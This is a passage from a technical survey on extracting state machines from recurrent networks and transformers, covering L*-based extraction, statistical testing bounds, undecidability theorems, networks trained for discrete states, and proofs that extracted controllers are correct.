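A membership query takes one run of the network. An equivalence query is much harder, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues answer it approximately by dividing the hidden space into cells and building a second automaton from them, with the search that Omlin and Giles used on their grid. They then walk through the two automata together, feeding both the same symbols, and note which state the proposed DFA is in when the walk first enters each cell. They look for two kinds of conflict:

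- The network and the proposed DFA disagree about the string read so far. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the DFA.
- Two strings, w and v, lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed DFA. Because the DFA is as small as possible, there must be a suffix s for which it accepts one of ws and vs and rejects the other. Weiss and colleagues run the network on both. If the network disagrees with the DFA on either, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the network treats w and v differently, so the cell was too coarse and they split it.

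The walk then starts again. When it finishes without a conflict, they accept the DFA.

For the faulty network described earlier, the comparison starts with the two-state DFA as the proposal and the whole hidden space as one cell. After the symbol 1, the hidden vector is still in that cell, but the DFA has moved from "even" to "odd". The network and the DFA both accept the empty string and reject 1, so the cell splits. The next step depends on where the hidden vector for 11 lies. If it shares a cell with the vector for 1, there is another conflict and another split, and the walk continues to 111, which is the counterexample. If it shares a cell with the starting vector, the two automata match, so the walk ends before it reaches 111 and the wrong DFA is accepted.

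Agreement between the two automata therefore doesn't prove that either matches the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. To avoid stopping too early, they supply one accepted and one rejected string as possible counterexamples from the start, and they make the first split much finer than the rest. That split cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 1,024 cells. For each later split, which adds only one cell, they train a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a boundary, here a curved one, as far as possible from the vectors on either side.

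A poor partition can make the method miss a difference between the network and the proposed DFA, but it can't add a false state to the final DFA, because L* creates a state only when the network's answers distinguish two strings. With k-means or a grid, a poor partition can produce states that correspond to nothing in the network's behaviour.

### Small grammars, brackets and email addresses

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with two layers of 100 units on each of the seven Tomita grammars. Their method extracted the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds. They then trained GRUs of 50, 100 and 500 units on random languages whose smallest DFAs had ten states over a three-letter alphabet, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. Eight of the nine extracted DFAs had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, the DFAs agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random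 strings, even at a length of 1,000. On the same networks, extraction using a grid with only two intervals per unit often produced more than 60,000 states and was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

In a wider set of 54 LSTMs and GRUs trained on random languages, the extraction finished with exactly the target language for 36 networks. For one other network, it stopped early, as described above, and accepted a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly.

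Balanced brackets are a harder test, because no DFA can recognise them at every nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 strings of letters and brackets, with the brackets nested up to 11 deep. They ran L* for up to 400 seconds, checking equivalence once with their partition and once with random strings.

| Network | Equivalence check | Agreement with the network on training strings | Deepest nesting the DFA handled |
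|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

With each counterexample, the DFA came to handle one more level of nesting. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested brackets, so random testing soon stopped finding counterexamples. The partition also helped find a string with unbalanced brackets that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified every training string correctly.

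The clearest failure was in an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. It correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The invalid strings in both sets were made the same way, by altering up to nine characters in valid addresses, so a perfect test score was weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of string.

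The method was useful for debugging that network but explained it poorly. After 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states that agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. L* treats every answer as exact, so each odd exception in the network's behaviour can require more states. Weiss and colleagues report that whenever a network has failed to learn its language, the method quickly finds a few counterexamples, then builds a large DFA and times out. They often found such networks, even among those with perfect test scores.

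### Splitting cells with a flat boundary

Training an SVM for every split takes time. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace it with a short calculation. If h₁ and h₂ are the two conflicting hidden vectors, the boundary is the hyperplane (a flat surface in many dimensions) halfway between them:

z = h₂ − h₁

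m = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

b = −z · m

The rule puts each new vector h with whichever of h₁ and h₂ is closer. If z · h + b is above 0, h goes on h₂'s side, and otherwise it goes on h₁'s side. For h₁ = (0.2, 0.4) and h₂ = (0.8, 0.4), z is (0.6, 0), m is (0.5, 0.4) and b is −0.3. The vector (0.6, 0.9) gives 0.36 − 0.3 = 0.06, so it goes on h₂'s side.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested this on LSTMs and GRUs with 16 hidden units, trained on the Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages. To find conflicts, they tried strings in order of length. They stopped when the strings were more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample, after more than ten splits without a new counterexample, or after ten seconds. Nine of the 27 LSTM extractions finished before the time limit, compared with five when they used SVMs for the splits. Most runs reached the time limit before completing the check.

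Even so, 25 of the 27 DFAs from LSTMs and 23 of the 27 from GRUs agreed fully with their networks on the test strings, including some from networks that misclassified strings. On the language with even numbers of both 0s and 1s, the LSTM and the GRU were each right on 83% of strings, and only half the strings each accepted were in the language. A network that accepted every string of even length would get the same scores. A reader could have used the DFAs to find out what these networks had learned instead.

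The worst result came from a language in which the fifth symbol from the end must be a 1. Its smallest DFA needs 2⁵ = 32 states to track the last five symbols. The DFA extracted from the LSTM had 28 states when time ran out, and it agreed with the network on only 68% of strings. The language's rule is simple, so a large DFA does not always mean that the network does something complicated.

### Testing with random sequences

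Random testing is a weaker way to find counterexamples, but it comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the DFA and the network disagree on more than a share ε of the sequences from some distribution. The chance that one random sequence shows no disagreement is then below 1 − ε. For n independent sequences it is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep this chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

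n = ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is 2.996 / 0.01, or 300 after rounding up. If the network and the automaton agree on 300 random sequences, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of disagreement is under 1%. Establishing a rate under 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 sequences. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states.

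L* makes many equivalence queries, though, and each gives a wrong DFA another chance to pass. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, therefore use a larger sample each time:

n(i) = (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

This limits the chance of wrongly accepting an automaton to δ/2 at the first query, δ/4 at the second and so on, so the total chance over the whole run is at most δ. With the same ε and δ, the first query needs 369 sequences and the tenth needs 993.

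The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the sequences. In the experiment above, a valid email address had to end in ".com", ".net", or ".co." followed by two letters. Fewer than one in 800,000 random strings over the language's 38 symbols end that way. If a network had learned the language correctly, a machine that rejected every string would almost certainly pass a test of 300 random strings, and the claim of under 1% disagreement would be true but useless. Sequences from real use would make a better test, but the guarantee would still not cover rarer inputs.

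Random testing has the advantage of needing only the network's accept-or-reject outputs, so it also works on transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state to partition. Da Silva and Yovine use it on transformers to learn grammars for languages with nested brackets. An earlier method for recurrent networks assumed, without checking, that the network rejected every badly matched string. Da Silva and Yovine ran the network on those strings too. For one transformer trained on matched brackets, the learned automaton grew from 2 states to as many as 53, because the extra queries revealed behaviour that no grammar of matched brackets could describe.

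*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the W-method, a software-testing technique that turns a state machine into a finite set of test strings. Any system that passes them all must behave identically to the machine on every input, provided that the system has no more states than the machine. A recurrent network rarely meets that condition, since one with 100 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers could have up to 2³²⁰⁰ different hidden vectors.

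### What theorems establish about equivalence

Marzouk notes that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two DFAs accept the same strings. When a recurrent network replaces one of the DFAs, whether this is possible depends on the kind of network and on what it outputs.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can always decide whether an Elman network with ReLU units and rational weights accepts at least one string. This also rules out a general algorithm for checking whether such a network is equivalent to a given DFA. A one-state DFA that rejects every string is equivalent to the network exactly when the network accepts none, so an equivalence algorithm would also decide whether the network accepts at least one string.

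Most of the other results concern networks that output a probability for each possible next symbol. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) showed that no algorithm can decide whether two such networks give every string the same probability. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proved the same for comparing a network with a probabilistic automaton, a state machine with a probability on each transition.

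Marzouk and de la Higuera's proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for every program. A ReLU network with exact fractions can simulate any program in its hidden state. They build one that reads only the letter a. While the program runs, the network gives "another a" and "end of string" a probability of 1/2 each, so a string of n a's has probability (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. If the program stops, the probabilities change. A one-state automaton that always uses 1/2 is therefore equivalent to the network if and only if the program never stops, so an algorithm that could decide equivalence would solve the halting problem. Nor can any algorithm compute a distance between the two models in general, because a distance of zero would mean they were equivalent.

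| Question | Assumptions about the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept any string? (Bollig) | Elman, ReLU, fractional weights | Undecidable |
| Do two networks give every string the same probability? (Chen and colleagues) | One ReLU layer, fractional weights | Undecidable |
| Do a network and a probabilistic automaton give every string the same probability? (Marzouk and de la Higuera) | One ReLU layer, fractional weights | Undecidable |
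| Do they agree on all strings of up to m symbols? (Marzouk and de la Higuera) | One ReLU layer, fractional weights | Decidable, but EXP-hard |
| Does any string's probability differ by more than c? (Marzouk and de la Higuera) | String probabilities add up to 1, any computable unit | Decidable |
| Does any string of up to N symbols differ by more than c? (Marzouk and de la Higuera) | String probabilities add up to 1, any computable unit | Decidable, but NP-hard |

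"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. "EXP-hard" means that the worst cases take exponential time. In the theorem, that time is relative to the number of digits in m, which is only four for a limit of 1,000 symbols, so the result is less restrictive than it sounds. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

The proof of decidability for unlimited lengths is simple. If each model's probabilities add up to 1, an algorithm can list strings until their total probability is at least 1 − c under both models. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c under each model, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. The list may be extremely long.

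The undecidability theorems don't cover the room-occupancy LSTM because they require ReLU units. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open the case of the smooth activation functions that LSTMs use. A real network also stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many hidden vectors, and an exhaustive check is possible in principle but would take far too long. The NP-hardness result holds even for a network whose numbers need only two bits each. These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a researcher may still be able to prove that a particular network matches a particular DFA.

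*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) checks whether a network satisfies a stated property, without seeking an automaton fully equivalent to the network. It uses black-box checking, which combines testing with model checking. Model checking automatically searches a finite machine for violations of a property.

### Large alphabets and states without names

L* has to extend every state's row by every symbol to close its table. This is easy with two symbols, but the comment classifier has a vocabulary of nearly 25,000 words, so a 20-state machine would need about 500,000 extended rows, each with one query per column. Sensor readings can take so many values that the table would never close.

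Rounding the readings makes the alphabet finite but still very large. Each symbol then stands for a range of readings, and the network may respond differently to two readings in the same range. L* cannot handle answers that depend on which reading the researcher picked.

L* also generates its own query strings, some of which would make no sense as data. A query to the hospital network might describe a patient whose heart rate alternates between 40 and 180 every hour. Training never corrected the network's output for such a patient, yet L* would add states to reproduce it. A surrogate built from recorded sequences avoids adding states for impossible patients, though it may be wrong about real but unusual ones.

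*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that learns automata with very large or infinite alphabets from recorded runs instead of queries. The method uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces exact values with sets guaranteed to contain them. A single transition can then cover a set of inputs, much as a branch of a decision tree does.

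The states that L* finds have no names either. In the three-state example, a person named one state "two or more 1s" after looking at the table. For each state, L* supplies a prefix that leads to it and the answers for a few suffixes. A person can work out names from these for a machine with three states, but probably not for one with 134.

Unlike majority labelling, the table gives evidence that two states differ. Kazhdan and colleagues' clusters sick_1 and sick_2 might differ only in the hour of the patient's stay. If L* separates two states, there is a specific continuation that, when added to a string leading to each state, makes the network accept one string and reject the other. A researcher could start from that continuation to name the states, and then list the inputs that lead to each, as Hou and Zhou did for film reviews.

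## Networks trained to have discrete states

The methods so far all start with a trained network. A developer who still controls the training can instead steer the network towards a small number of states, so that an extracted machine loses less of the network's behaviour. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out that limited precision already makes any recurrent network a finite automaton. That automaton has far too many states to read, so the number of states has to be small as well as finite.

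### State-regularised networks

Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, add a second stage to every step of the network. The first stage is the ordinary update, which gives a provisional vector u_t. The second stage compares u_t with k learned vectors s_1 to s_k, called centroids, and replaces it with a weighted average of them:

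u_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

α_i = exp(u_t · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_t · s_j / τ)

h_t = α_1 s_1 + … + α_k s_k

The middle line is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each centroid's score is its dot product with u_t, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the largest score dominates. The centroids resemble the centres in k-means, but training adjusts them along with the network's other weights.

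Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the two centroids are −1 and 1. The new hidden state is then tanh(u_t / τ). The table shows the result for two slightly different provisional values.

| Temperature τ | h_t when u_t = 0.5 | h_t when u_t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

At a temperature of 1, the two values stay apart, so the network can still carry information in the exact blend of centroids. At a temperature of 0.1, both values land almost exactly on the centroid at 1, which nearly erases the difference between them.

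Wang and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 0, the network moves between states exactly as a DFA does. The proof requires the hidden state to be the network's only memory. This is true of Elman networks and GRUs, but not of LSTMs, whose memory cell bypasses the centroids.

Extracting a DFA involves running the training strings through the network and recording which centroid has the largest weight after each symbol. For each centroid and symbol, the DFA keeps the most frequent next centroid. This needs no separate clustering, but it still discards the rarer transitions. There would be no rarer transitions if the network behaved exactly like a DFA, but the experiments used a temperature of 1, at which the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

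This hardly mattered on simple languages. Wang and colleagues first trained ordinary GRUs on the Tomita grammars and kept the five grammars on which a GRU reached 100% training accuracy within an hour. They trained state-regularised GRUs with 50 centroids on these five and extracted the smallest correct DFA every time. The five included the seventh Tomita grammar, on which Merrill and Tsilivis's k-means had failed with Elman networks. Each GRU used only as many centroids as the smallest DFA for its grammar has states.

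LSTMs were harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained them on balanced brackets nested up to five deep and tested them at depths of 10 to 20. An ordinary LSTM misclassified 33% of the test strings and a state-regularised one 26%. The state-regularised LSTM's error fell to 0.1% when they added peephole connections, which let the gates read the memory cell directly. That network used mainly two centroids, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and kept the nesting depth in its memory cell. A two-state machine extracted from the centroids would therefore omit the counting, which is most of the network's computation.

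The constraint didn't always reduce accuracy on real data. The table gives the test errors of LSTMs with peepholes on film reviews and on images of digits read one pixel at a time. For the two right-hand columns, Wang and colleagues pushed the weights towards a single centroid. For the last column, they also added random noise to the scores, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax.

| Task | No centroids | Weighted average | Nearly one centroid | Nearly one centroid, with noise |
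|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10.3% | 9.2% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Digits | 1.5% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

The soft average did better than the unconstrained network, but the versions closest to a true state machine did worse. The networks that the theorem covers did worse still on the digits, with errors of 13.6% for the state-regularised GRU and 31.9% for the Elman network. Neither had converged within the same number of training passes. The evidence for accuracy on real data therefore comes from networks with a second memory, while exact extraction has been tested on small formal languages.

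The centroids also still need names. In a five-centroid network for film reviews, "loved" and "realistic" led to one centroid, while "worst" and "terrible" led to another. A third centroid's top words were "but", "hadn", "college" and "even", which suggest no obvious concept.

### A Gaussian-mixture layer on a conveyor

In *Learning behavioral models by recurrent neural networks with discrete latent representations*, Brusaferri, Matteucci and colleagues (2020) instead added the discrete states after the main training. They worked with a pilot plant that repairs and recycles circuit boards. A conveyor carries the boards between stations, and a programmed controller reads on-off sensors and switches the motors. They trained a GRU with ten units to copy the controller from 10,000 recorded pairs of sensor readings and actions.

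They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the GRU's hidden vectors. This model treats the vectors as coming from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre μ_c, shape Σ_c and share π_c of the data. The probability that a hidden vector belongs to cloud c is

s_c = π_c N(h_t; μ_c, Σ_c) / Σ_j π_j N(h_t; μ_j, Σ_j)

where N is the density of a cloud at h_t. Unlike k-means clusters, the clouds can be long, tilted or partly overlapping. Brusaferri and colleagues inserted this calculation between the GRU and the output layers, so that the output could depend only on the cloud probabilities, and retrained the output layers.

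| Test accuracy | Conveyor (14 clouds) | Synthetic benchmark (10 clouds) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With the layer, before retraining | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| With the layer, after retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Finally, they ran the network again, recorded the most probable clouds and the transitions between them, and used these to draw a Moore machine. For the benchmark, the machine was equivalent to the one that had generated the data. For the conveyor, its states matched those in the controller's own program chart, except that it lacked the chart's initial state, which has no effect on the output. Separate training runs arranged the hidden vectors differently but led to equivalent machines, which is good evidence that the states didn't depend on a particular run.

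In Brusaferri and colleagues' equations, the GRU still computes h_t from the full vector h_{t-1}, and only the output passes through the clouds, although they describe the network as operating on discrete states. Transitions can therefore conflict, with the same cloud and input leading to different next clouds, even in a network with perfect accuracy. Their procedure gives a warning when a state has several outputs, but it does not check for conflicting transitions. The quantised bottlenecks that other researchers use for control policies avoid this problem by making the memory itself discrete.

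The conveyor was also a favourable case because its controller was a small deterministic state machine. A hospital patient is not a machine of that kind, so 14 clouds might not preserve the accuracy of a network that predicts mortality.

### Tree regularisation

A different constraint leaves the hidden states alone and simplifies the network's predictions. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, train a GRU to be accurate and, at the same time, easy for a decision tree to imitate. The training minimises

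λ Ω(W) + Σ loss(y, ŷ)

The second term measures the GRU's prediction errors. To compute Ω(W) for a GRU with weights W, they fit a tree to the GRU's predictions and take the average number of tests needed to reach an answer. If 80% of cases need one test and 20% need four, Ω is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. They chose this measure over the number of nodes because a tree with long paths for a few unusual cases can still be quick to use. A larger λ puts more weight on short paths.

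Gradient descent can't use Ω directly, since a small change in W may leave the tree unchanged or alter it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to estimate Ω from W, and use this smooth estimate instead. They refit the estimator as the GRU changes, because old examples of weights and path lengths become less relevant. When they refit it only every 25 passes through the data, training took about 4% longer than with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

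The AUC measures accuracy as the probability that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Among networks that small trees could imitate (average paths of 2 to 10 tests), tree regularisation raised the AUC on hospital patients with sepsis by 0.05 to 0.1 compared with standard penalties. This compares networks whose trees are roughly the same size, so it doesn't mean that tree regularisation made the best possible network more accurate.

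The fidelity of the final trees ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 over 12 prediction tasks. It was lowest for deaths in hospital among the sepsis patients, where the tree and network disagreed on almost one prediction in five. This tree also puzzled a sepsis specialist because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. He found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing.

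Wu and colleagues' trees predict outputs directly from input features, whereas the trees in Kazhdan and colleagues' machine predict transitions between states. Because Wu and colleagues' trees have no machine state, they can't show what the GRU remembers, which may explain part of the disagreement between the trees and the GRU. The same penalty could in principle apply to trees that predict transitions, which would shorten the rules in a machine like Kazhdan and colleagues'.

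Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which a hidden Markov model supplies discrete states and a tree-regularised GRU corrects its predictions. The hybrid's GRU needed an average path of 28 tests to reach an AUC of 0.88 in predicting mechanical ventilation, compared with 60 for a GRU alone, though 28 tests are still a lot to follow by hand.

### Training a network to yield a transducer

Ginn and colleagues trained their Elman networks with a transducer in mind. For each training pair, such as "run" and "runs", a program first aligns the input and output letters. The final "s" has no partner, so it joins the output of the "n", which becomes "ns". The network then learns to predict each piece of output from its hidden state and the next input letter:

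p(y_{t+1}) = softmax(W_y [h_t, x_{t+1}])

A Mealy machine has the same structure. Training also penalises the spectral norm of the update's weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector. A small norm keeps small differences between hidden states from growing, so nearby states are more likely to stay together.

After training, they cluster the hidden vectors with k-means and record the transitions between clusters. If a cluster has two common but conflicting transitions for the same letter, they train a classifier to split it. They treat conflicts below a chosen frequency as noise and keep the more common transition. They also run the network on artificial words, because a transducer can't process a word it has no path for. On inflection and pronunciation data, leaving out the artificial words lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

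On inflected words, the transducers were more accurate in 21 of 22 languages than those from two versions of OSTIA, an older algorithm that learns without a network. Their accuracy was 99.3% for Chewa and 38.3% for Tagalog, compared with 100% and 77.8% for hand-written transducers. Pronunciation was harder, with accuracies from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. One reason is that the network reads from left to right. The "c" in "cat" and "cent" sounds different because of the next letter, which the network hasn't read when it has to output a sound.

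Ginn and colleagues expected the special training objective to separate the states better than training the network to accept or reject pairs of words, but a comparison on four data sets showed no clear trend. The machines also remained large. The Cebuano transducer has 280 states, while the equally accurate handwritten one has 30. The extra states may not matter to a user who wants correct word forms, but they are a serious drawback for someone who wants to understand the network.

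### From small networks to Python code

The designs above lead to machines that approximate their networks. Exact extraction aims to lose nothing. Van Rossem and Saxe came close without any constraint, because training had pulled the hidden vectors of their parity network almost perfectly together. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated a similar idea for 62 small tasks on lists of bits or integers. Their method, MIPS, has four stages:

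1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that reaches 100% accuracy on test data.
2. Simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden space, which leaves the outputs the same, and round weights that are within 0.01 of an integer.
3. Cluster the hidden vectors and replace each cluster with bits or integers. The network's update and output functions then become lookup tables.
4. Search for a short formula that reproduces each table, and insert the formulas into a Python program.

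The third stage relies on regular spacing between cluster centres. For example, the gaps between centres at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5. The centres equal 1.5 × n + 0.2 for n = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS replaces them with these integers. A formula over integers can cover values that never occurred in the data, such as n = 3, which a table would leave blank.

Binary addition shows the whole process. The network reads one bit from each number at every step, and its hidden vectors form four clusters, which stand for two bits. One bit is the output and the other is the carry. The lookup table depends only on how many of the two input bits and the old carry are 1:

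| Number of 1s | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the generated program, the output is the "exclusive or" of the three bits, and the new carry is 1 if their sum is above 1. This is the standard method of adding with a carry. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program-verification tool, to prove that the Python program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, but the proof does not cover the network.

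MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy, so MIPS failed on about half of the small networks even though all of them had passed their tests perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

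The method failed for two main reasons. In some networks, noise put a few wrong integers in the lookup table, and the formula search couldn't find the rule, although a person could still guess it. Other networks used continuous quantities instead of discrete states, for instance to find the most frequent number in a list, so a lookup table was the wrong form of explanation.

### Differentiable finite-state transducers

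Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, start from a network whose form is already close to a transition table. It has one matrix for each input symbol, and its update is

h_t = A[x_t] h_{t-1}

There is no σ or other curve in this update. For parity, let "even" be the vector (1, 0) and "odd" be (0, 1). The matrix for the symbol 0 leaves every vector as it is, and the matrix for 1 swaps the two entries:

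A[0] = [1 0; 0 1]

A[1] = [0 1; 1 0]

The semicolon separates the rows. Column j of each matrix gives the state that follows state j on that symbol. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) proves that this construction works for every finite-state controller, using a vector with one entry per state and matrices of only 0s and 1s.

Training rarely produces such tidy matrices. A change of coordinates replaces A[x] with R A[x] R⁻¹ for some invertible matrix R, and the network behaves exactly as before if its other parameters are changed to match. The new matrix entries may show no obvious pattern, so the state machine still has to be extracted.

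In the experiments, the network controls an agent on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the agent reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol and moves. Two more sets of matrices, B and C, score the possible symbols and moves. The agent can store intermediate results on the grid, so a controller with a few states can multiply numbers of any length. The training data record the symbols an expert program read and wrote and the moves it made at each step, but not its internal states.

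After training on 25 recorded additions of binary numbers with up to three digits, the network could add numbers of 5,000 digits, the largest size tested. One such sum takes about 50 million steps, and every step must be right. A network with 4,335 weights also learned to act as a universal interpreter, which runs any Turing machine (a simple formal model of a computer program) written on the grid. It learned from 75 records covering five programs and then also ran five others correctly.

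#### Two ways to extract the controller

In the softmax version of the network, every column of A, B and C is a probability distribution. An entry in A[x] is then the probability of moving from one state to another on symbol x. To obtain a discrete controller, Papazov and colleagues keep only the largest entry in each column.

Before doing so, they continue training with a growing penalty of 1 − Σ p_i² on each column. This is the Gini impurity from the section on decision trees, and it pushes each column towards a single choice. By the end, the largest entry in every column was within about 0.0000002 of 1. Because of the constraint, the softmax networks couldn't learn even small training sets for decimal arithmetic, which the unconstrained networks mastered.

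For the unconstrained version, they group nearby hidden states:

1. Run the network on sample inputs and record its hidden vectors and actions.
2. Link any two vectors closer than a distance ε. Each set of linked vectors becomes a state.
3. If one state and symbol lead to several states, merge those states.
4. If a state now has conflicting actions for the same symbol, halve ε and start again from the recorded vectors.

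Unlike majority voting, this method keeps every recorded transition, and the resulting state machine reproduces every sample run. Transitions that never occurred in the samples stay undefined.

| Task | States in the expert program | States from grouping | States from largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Universal interpreter | 15 | 44 | 28 |

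The extracted controllers are larger than the expert programs even after minimisation. They may behave differently from those programs in situations that no valid input produces, and minimisation has to preserve those differences.

#### Proving that the controllers are correct

Testing alone can't settle whether an extracted controller is right. Papazov and colleagues prove that no general algorithm can find a length such that two grid controllers that agree on all inputs up to that length must also agree on all longer ones. They also built a faulty 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the expert on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones.

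They therefore prove equivalence by induction. They divide the expert's work into phases (an invented example would be "carrying a 1 to the next column") and match each phase with one or more states of the extracted controller. They then show that

- both controllers start in matching states;
- from matching states, any symbol they can meet makes both write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching states again;
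- the phases cover everything that can happen on a valid input.

If the two have agreed so far, they receive the same next symbol and so agree on the next step. This proves that they agree on inputs of every length. The second part of the proof required 50 separate checks for binary addition by grouping and 1,509 for decimal multiplication.

There are eight such proofs, five for controllers obtained by grouping and three for those obtained from largest entries. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote them, Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program checks the individual transitions. The proofs imply that the extracted interpreters correctly simulate every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input.

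#### When the proof also covers the network

The eight proofs are about the extracted controllers. Each extraction method needs a further condition before its proof applies to the neural network.

Grouping requires graph stability, which means that no further valid run, however long, may change the extracted machine except by renaming its states. The experiments give evidence that this condition holds but can't prove it. The interpreter's machine stopped changing after 23 of 100 sample runs. The machine for decimal multiplication kept changing until about run 1,870 of 2,000, so the evidence there is much weaker.

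For the softmax version, the condition is bounded leakage. Let e_q be the vector with a 1 for the discrete controller's current state q and 0 elsewhere. At every step of every valid run, the network's hidden vector must satisfy

‖h_t − e_q‖₁ ≤ ε, with ε + 2ρ < μ

The left side sums the differences between the entries of the two vectors. Rounding can change each output score by at most ρ, and μ is the smallest margin by which a correct action outscores any other. If μ is 0.98 and ρ is 0.01, the network still chooses the correct action as long as ε is below 0.96.

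Even with such sharp columns, small leaks can add up and violate this condition. If each step moved one ten-millionth of the probability off the correct state and none of it returned, less than 1% would remain on that state after 50 million steps. Leaked probability may well return when two paths lead to the same state, and some softmax networks completed additions of that length without an error. Showing that the leakage stays bounded for all lengths would still take a separate proof. The condition would hold automatically if every entry were exactly 0 or 1 and the computer's arithmetic preserved those values.

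### Whether this explains the network already in use

If a hospital already uses a network to predict mortality, and trains a second network with discrete states but keeps using the first, a state machine extracted from the second explains only the second. The two networks could have similar accuracy even if one relies on blood pressure and the other on age. The state machine would be at best a surrogate for the first network, and the hospital would have to measure its fidelity, as with any other surrogate.

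The objection no longer applies if the hospital can switch to the constrained network. Wu and colleagues note that deep networks often have many solutions of similar accuracy, so a developer may be able to choose one that is easier to explain. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the constraint increases error, which the developer can measure before choosing a network. The constraint did not increase error on the conveyor task, but the digit-reading network's error rose from 1.5% to 4.1% when each state had to be close to one centroid.

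Brusaferri and colleagues suggest adding their layer to networks already in use, which falls between these cases. Their method retrains only the output layers, so the recurrent part behaves as before and the clouds describe hidden vectors that the original GRU produces. However, the retrained layers map those vectors to outputs in a new way.

When extraction is exact enough, a developer can also discard the network and run the extracted machine instead. Ginn and colleagues intend their transducers for this use. Running the extracted controllers would make the conditions on leakage and graph stability irrelevant, because the proofs apply directly to those controllers. The hospital would have to accept a three-state machine's predictions in place of the network's, even for patients on whom the two disagree.

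## State machines extracted from control policies

A control policy is a rule for choosing an agent's actions. The room-occupancy network does not affect the readings it receives, but a policy that steers a robot partly determines what the robot observes next. A surrogate that chooses one wrong action may therefore end up in situations the network would never have reached. Researchers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training favours those that lead to more reward, such as points in a game.

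An agent needs memory when different situations look the same to it. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, give an example with five situations, three of which produce the same observation, "blue". The agent must reach a target with a probability of at least 0.9. A controller with one state must follow the same rule in every blue situation, and if that rule is "go up", it reaches the target with a probability of only 1/3. A controller with two states can meet the requirement by alternating between going up and going down.

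### Inserting a quantised bottleneck

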